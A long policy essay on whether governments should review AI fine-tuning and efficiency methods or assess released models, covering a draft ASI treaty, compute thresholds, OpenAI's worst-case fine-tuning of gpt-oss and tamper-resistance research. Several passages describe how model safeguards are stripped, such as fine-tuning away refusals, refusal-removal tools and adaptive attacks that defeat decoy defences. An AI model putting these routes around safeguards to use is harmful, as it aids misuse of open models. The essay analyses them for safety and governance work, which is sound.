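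Supporters of a treaty worry much more about artificial superintelligence (ASI) than about criminals fine-tuning a downloaded model. The draft treaty defines ASI as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Supporters argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system share human goals, so governments should stop anyone from building one, for decades if necessary. A pre-release risk assessment seems too weak to them because it would let some efficiency research through, and they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

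### Why limits on computing power need limits on research

The treaty mainly restricts computing power. It sets three limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (NVIDIA data-centre chips) to be housed in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The figures in the last column are based on chips running at half their top speed in an 8-bit format.

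| Operations in one run | Rule above this limit | Time to reach it with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | No further training of a finished model | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | No training of any model | 2 years |

Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster would therefore need two years to reach the final limit, but better algorithms would shorten the time needed to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls three-fold each year. After four years, that number would be 81 times smaller, and the same cluster could match today's two-year run in nine days. At the six-fold annual rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated, the same reduction would take about two and a half years.

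Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By the estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. They mention that a future jump could come from a method that makes much better use of the computation spent on fine-tuning.

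The logic is sound, but Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large training runs most. If future improvements do too, small clusters will become dangerous more slowly than this arithmetic implies.

### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems"
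- decentralized training that could produce ASI outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the limits on operations
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't also improve general abilities.

An international office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Scientists could continue controlled work, but their governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division. Governments would have to stop prohibited work and punish people who did it. The draft would also forbid governments from assisting prohibited work, including by funding, teaching, hosting or publishing it.

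The division could redraw these boundaries as the science changed. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

A separate treaty article would limit any training run above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list, which is closer to the review of methods that Hagendorff had in mind. A new optimizer or adapter would need approval before anyone used it at that scale, even if the paper describing it were already public.

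### Would adapters, quantization and offloading be covered?

The draft doesn't name LoRA or QLoRA, which are already public. Article VIII is about new research, so the practical question is how it would treat their successors.

A successor to LoRA has a fair chance of falling outside the article's restrictions. The treaty measures computing in operations, and LoRA saves only about a third of those, while its large saving is in memory. Using smaller numbers through quantization wouldn't help anyone evade the limits, because the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total of operations, whichever is higher, so a 4-bit operation counts at least as much as a 16-bit one.

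The commentary is much broader. In it, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", a description that fits almost any paper on adapters. A researcher couldn't tell from the draft which standard the Research Controls division would apply.

The treaty also limits the total memory on an unmonitored cluster's AI chips to 1,280 GB. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 entirely on GPUs would exceed that, but KVCache-AI's software brought the job far below the limit by offloading, which moves parts of a model into a computer's ordinary memory. An inspector could reasonably say that such software undermines the memory limit. But it doesn't get around the limits on operations, and it runs so slowly that reaching them would take a very long time.

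The case for a treaty depends largely on whether modifying an existing model counts as developing a more dangerous one. An adapter that teaches a model a company's house style doesn't bring superintelligence closer. Reinforcement learning with LoRA is harder to dismiss, given how quickly it improved Kimi K3 at mathematics. If superintelligence is likely to come from further training of existing models, making that training cheaper brings it closer, but adapters matter little if it requires a new and much larger model.

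Under either reading, the treaty would not prevent most misuse of existing models. A single H100 running at full 16-bit speed for a day performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which inspectors become involved. A person could remove a downloaded model's safeguards with much less computation than that. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using open-weight models already released, and aim only to prevent large modifications. The treaty would mainly reduce the hazard that Chan and colleagues describe by preventing the release of stronger models that people could modify.

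### Born secret

American law already allows the government to suppress some research before publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists unless the government releases it. The rule covers even information that someone works out privately, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

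Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, when a patent application has implications for national security, an agency can order the inventor not to publish, disclose or even use the invention. Scher and colleagues report hundreds of such orders on encryption patents alone, and cite the export controls that held back commercial encryption until 1996.

They cite these laws as evidence that governments can impose such restrictions, but acknowledge that precedent doesn't show a restriction will work. These precedents apply only loosely to fine-tuning methods. Someone who learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium to build one, while someone who reads the QLoRA paper needs a graphics card to use the method. Secrecy orders apply to inventors who have sought patents, but researchers who develop adapters usually put the paper and code online, so a government would learn of the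 method at the same time as everybody else.

### Detecting banned research

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could detect violations of such a ban by secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups working without permission. He lists 28 measures, including whistleblower rewards and sting operations, some of which would need years of development.

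Small experiments are a serious obstacle to such a treaty. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". The draft treaty would require monitoring only for clusters at least twice that size, so the owner wouldn't have to declare it.

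Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the best models eventually need a big cluster, which is easier for inspectors to find. Inspectors could then check whether the code running there used any unfamiliar method. They could also interview and monitor the people able to advance the most capable models, since Scher puts their number only in the thousands or tens of thousands.

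Neither applies well to enabling techniques. An engineer can show that a new way of storing weights saves memory by testing it on one graphics card, and many people who have never trained a leading model can do this. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

A ban might still reduce the spread of these techniques, because they become widely useful only when someone publishes them. An engineer could develop a better adapter in secret but couldn't add it to a popular library without attracting attention. Scher notes that inspectors could read what appears online to find people who publish despite the ban. He also guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban would do more to keep convenient tools from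 hobbyists than to stop governments from developing their own.

For companies that declare their work, Scher suggests that researchers register plans in advance and submit results before publication. Automated tools could do much of the checking. He acknowledges that predicting the later effects of research is inherently hard. He also leaves open which research to ban. That choice affects how well automated checks would work, because software can probably tell training a model from running one more easily than it can tell a forbidden training method from a permitted one.

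He worries most about secret data centres. If AI systems become able to do the research themselves, a violator will still need chips but will no longer need rare experts. He is still unsure whether countries could verify a ban.

### What the drafters concede, and what critics reply

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow but expect them to be "somewhat broad within AI". They admit that prohibition is difficult when the relevant know-how has spread through the private sector, and that there is no political will for the agreement today. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with hotlines and information exchanges between the United States and China.

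Delay also weakens the plan. The draft relies mainly on controlling training, which Scher and colleagues say would no longer be enough once AI could automate much of AI research. Governments would then also have to control what people did with finished models. That point may be close. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research.

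The drafters address the objection that a treaty of this kind could help authoritarian governments, because it involves monitoring researchers and centralizing chips. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. That reply will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Scher accepts that some of his verification measures could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research nobody intended to restrict.

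Another objection is that society usually copes with dangerous technology by building defences. Scher and colleagues answer that attack may be much cheaper than defence in some fields, such as biological weapons, and that attackers may have the advantage at first even where defenders eventually win. This is a reason to slow the development of the most capable models, but it supports a ban on memory-saving research only to the extent that such research makes those models easier to build.

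The libertarian magazine Reason objects that an American bill, discussed below, would ban AI systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The same objection applies more strongly to Article VIII, which would ban a method for what other people might later build with it. Supporters can answer that waiting for the harm makes no sense if the harm is extinction. The disagreement is then about how likely a particular method is to contribute to extinction, and nobody has a good estimate of that for a better adapter.

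### Bills before the US Congress

No major AI bill before Congress in late 2026 appears to regulate efficiency methods as such. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). MONITOR goes furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act said that it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A university group publishing a new form of quantization would fall outside that focus.

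The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is closer in spirit to the treaty. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

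The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. This limits what a model can do but leaves human researchers free to invent and publish a cheaper training method. Casar also wants a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Such a law could affect efficiency research done by AI systems, depending on how it defined the term. Reason notes that the current bill uses the term once without defining it.

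*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A new technique that made models easier to modify, such as cheaper fine-tuning, could therefore make a legal model illegal under the bill, although the person who published the technique would have broken no rule.

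## The case for assessing models and leaving methods alone

Assessing models before release and leaving methods alone is a milder position than a research ban. The main argument for it is that a fine-tuning method does little harm until someone applies it to a capable model. The equations behind LoRA have not changed since 2021, and they have become more worrying only because developers have published much stronger models to use them on. A developer about to publish weights can also assume that attackers will try every known method, so a thorough assessment of the model takes those methods into account.

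### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who gains from savings like this. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing. The function f_h turns money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms.

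When efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the biggest spenders too. Suppose a large company, a mid-sized firm and a hobbyist keep their budgets fixed while efficiency improves. The company is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability. The firm and then the hobbyist follow, but by then the company has a better model that neither of them can reproduce.

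Ho and colleagues' formula, C = k log F + b, gives a rough idea of the delay. Better methods raise b by the same amount for everyone, so the gap between two developers depends only on how much computation (F) each uses. A 1,000-fold difference in computation gives a gap of 0.168 × ln 1,000, or 1.16 points on their scale. Since b rises by 0.297 a year, the smaller developer needs 3.9 years to reach the larger one's present level. Cheaper chips would shorten that wait, but it would be longer if new methods mostly help large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

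Publishing the weights removes most of the wait. Pilz and colleagues point out that a release lets others skip the investment, and that the developer can't reverse it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the start of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A hobbyist who would need years to train a capability can therefore download it within months of its first appearance. No efficiency paper shortens the wait by that much, and only a few developers can publish such weights.

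Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should concentrate on the largest investors in computing. They suggest compulsory evaluations and risk assessments for large training runs, and arrangements for sharing the results. Developers could then make use of the time before a capability spreads. For instance, the company with the strongest model could find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect such oversight to address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

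They also describe cases where it would not. If performance in some field hits a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. In biology, even a much better model might not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. Some specialised models are also cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a rule aimed at developers who spend heavily on training could miss a dangerous biological model that needed as little computation.

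The theory is about training from scratch, and it fits fine-tuning less well. A company with a data centre gains little from QLoRA because it already has enough memory, so nearly all the benefit goes to people with small machines. QLoRA therefore has a large access effect and hardly any performance effect. The leaders keep their lead, since it comes from the original training, but that lead protects other people only if the leaders use some of it for defence.

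### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer who wants to assume that attackers will use every known method has to try some of those methods. OpenAI did so before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about an altered version.

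This was a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer measures how dangerous a model becomes once others modify it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal techniques for reinforcement learning. Some of the training cut the model's refusals to almost zero without harming its general abilities. The rest was meant to improve its skill in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it trained on 264 challenges from security competitions and similar sources.

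OpenAI compared the results with its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss answered written questions about biology very well but did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High, by one point on one in-house biology test and scored lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

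The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, which had already been a major focus of the original training. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the model's score, and none added more than four percentage points.

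OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the altered model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The release therefore seemed to add little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already cause. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they fine-tuned it but not its rivals.

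The test still works well for methods that only save money, because producing the same model for less doesn't make it more dangerous. A much cheaper adapter would let poorer attackers do what OpenAI's team did, but that team had plenty of money and its model stayed below the threshold.

Assessing the model works less well for methods that get more out of it, because a test in 2025 could not measure what a technique from 2027 would add. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their software tools were basic. They did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training, and they think doing so might have raised the scores. The safety margin may not have been wide either, because OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

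Governments have begun to run tests that are simpler than worst-case fine-tuning but measure only what a model can already do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3 with that of American closed models. The closed models had their system-level safeguards switched off so that the scores would reflect the most those models could do.

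### Safeguards that survive modification

Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new approaches. One approach is to make models that are hard to turn to harmful uses. Researchers have had the most success with this by removing dangerous material from the data before training.

In the best-known example, Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of that kind of text. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for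 example through a search tool.

Those 300 million tokens cost very little to process. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight per token, so the attack needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed would finish in nine hours, for less than $20 if the chip rents for $2 an hour. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text is much harder. Filtering therefore holds back people who lack that text, and a better adapter would do little to help them.

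Filtering has to be thorough, though. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way.

The Deep Ignorance results now look less secure. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a preparatory step requiring no extra data or training let a filtered model learn nearly as fast as an unfiltered one. After the same short fine-tuning, the filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly and the unfiltered model 68.9%. On questions held back from training, the filtered model scored 54% with the step and 45% without it, while the unfiltered model scored 60%.

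Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artifact. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the step closed only about 60% of the gap on the held-back questions and they ran just three short trials of each set-up. But they also proved that knowing how much harmful information a model contains isn't enough to guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it, so a developer can't certify a model as safe just by showing that the filter worked.

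In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by actively suppressing a subject during the model's initial training, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. But this comparison measures the speed of relearning, which Rosati and colleagues had just shown can be misleading.

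#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model and an upgraded version of Kimi K3, in October 2026 after filtering material about cyberattacks out of the training data. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, adds that Moonshot also removed such material from the model's reinforcement learning exercises.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

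| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because a model that is good at ordinary programming can work out much of what else hacking requires. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend what open models can do in hacking, and it could say it hadn't because of DeepSeek's score. These scores describe the model as released. A worst-case fine-tuning test would show how much of the missing 9.5 points someone could restore with their own hacking data.

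#### Editing a finished model

Training a model from scratch on filtered data cannot protect a model that already exists. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a faster defence, which edits a small number of weights in a finished model. Public tools can remove a model's refusals without training by locating the part of its internal activity that produces them. The edit adds a decoy, so that the tool removes something harmless instead. Each run takes about two minutes on one A100, an older data-centre chip, while defences that rely on training take between one and fifteen hours.

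Against the standard form of this attack, the decoy cut the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model obeyed from 85% to 1.8%. The share stayed below 10% in all six model families that Muhamed and colleagues studied most closely. A stronger automated tool succeeded 89% of the time against the unprotected model, 18% against the decoy, and 1.3% against the best trained defence that kept the model's answers coherent. When the attacker repeatedly adapted to the defence, it succeeded up to 65% of the time against the decoy, and the best trained defence did only slightly better at 58%.

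The defence therefore works well against casual users of public tools and poorly against a persistent expert. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker does no fine-tuning and has no copy of the unprotected model, so their results give no reason to expect much protection against fine-tuning, which LoRA and QLoRA make cheap. The edit preserves only refusals, so any dangerous knowledge stays in the model.

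These safeguards are hard to compare because researchers attack them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) observes that the field had no standard approach and introduces a common set of attacks and measurements. Until developers adopt a standard, an official who reads that a model is "tamper-resistant" needs to ask which attacks it resisted and for how long.

### What the law covers now

Current laws mostly follow the logic of Pilz and colleagues. They place duties on the developers of large models and leave techniques alone.

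The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must evaluate it, including with adversarial testing, and reduce the risks found. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, although it excuses providers of smaller open-source models from some paperwork. A worst-case fine-tuning test would be an obvious way for a provider of open weights to comply, but the Act doesn't mention such a test.

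The Act treats tools much more lightly. Companies that supply components for high-risk AI systems normally have to give the system's provider the information it needs. Article 25 exempts anyone who publishes tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is itself a general-purpose model. A free training library such as bitsandbytes clearly falls under that exemption. The Act also does not cover research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a researcher who publishes a new form of quantization does not have to assess its risks under the Act.

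People who modify models can acquire duties, but only if the modification uses a lot of computation. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a modifier as a new provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

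Consider someone who fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for this purpose. At six operations per weight per token, the job takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The higher substitute limit, a third of 10²⁵, is about 8,000 times larger than the full fine-tuning job. LoRA skips about a third of the arithmetic, so the same limit is about 12,000 times larger than a LoRA job. Even the lower substitute limit, a third of 10²³, is about 80 times larger than the full fine-tuning job.

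The Commission's rule would cover a company that rebuilds a model, but almost nobody who removes its safeguards. Training and full fine-tuning both take about six operations per weight per token, so a modifier who keeps the model the same size reaches the rule's limit only by using a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or five trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. A million dollars, the low end of the attacker's budget in OpenAI's test, would buy roughly 7 × 10²³ operations on rented H100s at the price and speed assumed earlier, about a fifth of the limit for a systemic-risk model.

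California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, also requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The main duties of both laws don't apply to a university group or a volunteer who maintains a library, even if their software greatly reduces the cost of fine-tuning.

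Fixed thresholds become somewhat less effective as training gets more efficient. At the six-fold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about sixteen months. The laws would then cover the first developer to reach the capability but miss some of those who reproduced it. That is acceptable if governments use the delay to prepare, as Pilz and colleagues recommend, but a threshold does not require them to.

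China may soon regulate some techniques directly. According to InternetUA's summary, it proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban the export of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict the export of tools that find software flaws automatically. Both have an obvious use in attacks, and a method that only saves memory would presumably remain unrestricted.

### Methods that arrive after the assessment

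The main objection to assessing only models is that someone can modify a released model with a method developed after the assessment. The developer can't recall the weights when that happens. OpenAI's model card recommends testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", but better methods keep extending that range.

One careful assessment is already out of date. Deep Ignorance appeared in August 2025, and Rosati and colleagues challenged its results fourteen months later. New training methods can also bring out abilities that earlier testers missed. Someone assessing an open model in 2023 would have had little reason to try the kind of reinforcement learning that later made Kimi K3 better at mathematics.

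How much the objection matters depends on whether the developer was relying on modification being expensive. OpenAI's test assumed a rich attacker, so cheaper methods don't change its conclusion. A developer who releases a model because altering it would be expensive has a weaker case, and safeguards like the one in *DETER* work by making harmful fine-tuning more expensive. If the cost of fine-tuning fell sixfold each year, a twentyfold increase would be cancelled out in about twenty months. That rate comes from research on training models from scratch, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that developers who rely on such safeguards have more reason than others to watch for new methods.

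Methods that draw more ability out of a model are harder to plan for. The usual answer is to leave a safety margin by withholding any model that comes close to a dangerous level in a worst-case test. Nobody seems to know how wide the margin should be. Wallace and colleagues' alternative techniques improved scores by at most four points, which is mildly reassuring, but they tested one model in one field with the techniques of 2025.

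A developer can also delay publishing the weights. While a model runs only on the company's servers, the company can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so outsiders had at most twelve days to look for problems while the company controlled the model. A gap of several months would allow much more testing, though users who want to run the model themselves would have to wait. After the weights are out, assessors can still warn governments and influence the next release, but they can't protect anyone from the copies already downloaded.

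Another reply is that by the time a better method arrives, attackers will have stronger models to choose from, so an old model will add little marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that, by this reasoning, each release can look harmless beside the previous one while the series moves towards a dangerous level. They recommend judging absolute risk as well. Moonshot's scores show how fast this can happen. Moonshot's score of 81% looked unremarkable beside DeepSeek's 85.7%, but Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released only three months earlier, scored 33.3%.

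Anyone reviewing a new modification method would have to estimate its effect on every open-weight model already published, and on others that don't exist yet. A reviewer assessing a model at least has a particular model to measure. For a general method such as LoRA, that seems a good reason to put the effort into assessing models instead.

That reason is weaker when a technique's whole purpose is to defeat safeguards, and researchers who test models already treat such techniques differently. Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper would help attackers, described their procedure only in outline and kept the altered weights private. Muhamed and colleagues devised a stronger attack to test their defence, and published it after judging it a natural extension of public methods. Both groups assessed a method before releasing it, though they did so themselves and no law required it.

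## The case that reviewing methods is pointless or harmful

Dettmers and colleagues assessed QLoRA themselves and decided that releasing it would do more good than harm. Their paper's thirteen-sentence section on broader impacts already contains much of what opponents of review argue.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" describes its method as an "equalizing factor" that narrows the gap between large corporations and small teams with consumer graphics cards. It estimates that an iPhone 12 Plus could fine-tune a model on 3 million tokens a night while charging, which would let people adapt a model without sending their data to a company. Only two of the thirteen sentences in the paper's discussion of broader impacts deal with misuse. The paper calls fine-tuning "a dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm", but argues that language models are spreading quickly anyway,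 and that equal access allows better independent analysis than leaving the technology to corporations that don't release models or code for auditing.

This is a thin risk assessment. It names no particular misuse and doesn't discuss other ways of releasing the work, such as publishing the paper before the software. Elsewhere in the paper, the team did measure one harm, social bias, but in a model rather than in the method. Their 65-billion-parameter chatbot scored 43.5 on a test where lower means less biased, against 66.6 for the LLaMA model it was built on. That result doesn't show what other people would do with QLoRA. Opponents of review would reply that no assessor could have done much better.

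### A general method gives a reviewer little to assess

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. He counts AI models among such devices because they are mathematical functions that do nothing until someone uses them. He would therefore regulate uses, mostly by holding users rather than toolmakers liable for harm. Howard was writing about models, but his argument fits methods better, since a method such as LoRA does nothing until a user supplies a model and some data.

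Carpenter (2024) has similar doubts about licensing advanced models the way the US Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. Such licensing needs a clearly defined product and experiments that reveal its harms, and he thinks advanced AI meets both requirements poorly. A method like LoRA would meet them even less well.

No review could meet Howard's standard of a guarantee, but an assessor only has to judge which harms are likely. How hard that is depends on the method. An assessor can tell almost nothing about the likely harms of a new optimizer that saves memory in every kind of training, but needs no foresight to recognise the main use of a program that strips the refusals from any model its user names. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which was willing to kill and would hardly have worried about lawsuits.

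Some research falls between general methods and tools with a single harmful use. Public tools that remove a model's refusals build on studies of the internal activity that produces those refusals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents assigned to make small models safer used the same studies to help a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. An assessor who had suppressed the studies to prevent the tools would also have prevented this defence. Generality is therefore a good reason not to review methods like LoRA one by one, but it is no reason to exempt a finished tool whose only use is harmful.

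### The burden on small groups

Rules often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern how people use it. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a case where that assumption failed. A 2025 California law required operating system providers to ask for users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft could do this fairly easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which may have no central user accounts. The law also appeared to cover people who had only contributed code. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised it to exempt software components and anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it.

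Slater thinks duties should match what people know and control, and he doesn't want to exempt open projects from all of them. The maintainers of a training library have few duties by that test, because they don't know who downloads it and can't stop anyone from using it. But researchers who invent a method know better than anyone what it does and how much it saves, so it seems fair to ask them to write that down, though it would be unfair to ask them to monitor its users.

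A rule tied to publication would also affect only people who publish. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its best internal training techniques, which the rule would not cover if they were never published. A university group that published a weaker method would have to go through review, and might share less next time. Supporters of review can correctly reply that a method nobody outside a company can use doesn't help outside criminals, but the rule would still be unfair and would not address any danger from the companies themselves.

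The burden would depend on the form of review. Writing thirteen sentences would not delay a university group, but months of consultation with outside experts would. AI could also greatly increase the number of methods to review. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues proposed 1,601 training methods. If a human spent an hour reviewing each, at the $150 an hour that the team paid its human researchers, the review would cost about $240,000. Chen and colleagues instead used an AI monitor, which checked each method's code before it ran against three rules, including a ban on using test data. Monitoring like this is cheap, but checking code against a rule is much easier than predicting misuse.

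Exempting volunteers from review would spare them work, but it would also exempt much of the software that lets beginners use these methods. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, compromises by largely excluding free software supplied outside commercial activity and placing lighter duties on certain "open-source software stewards". A similar rule for training libraries would probably cover a company like Hugging Face but not a student who posts code.

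### Concentration of power

Howard worries more about the concentration of power. He argues that if nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, the only way to prevent misuse is to restrict the weights to a few people and let everyone else use a limited service such as ChatGPT. The people with the weights can do far more than anyone else, including fine-tune them and use them to build better models. Howard expects rivals to steal the weights or spend around $100 million training their own. He fears that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the gap between those who have the weights and those who don't could lead to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

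*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models, cites critics who think that even the most open releases fail to democratize research because research still takes data-centre hardware. Cheap fine-tuning partly removes that barrier. If a review board held back the techniques that make it possible, open weights would be worth less to everyone without a data centre.

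In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe more everyday dangers of relying on a few models. One security flaw could expose thousands of apps, and every employer using the same model could reject the same job applicant. They also doubt that governments could keep enforcing a licensing system as training gets cheaper, and they put the cost of Falcon, a leading open language model of 2023, below $1 million.

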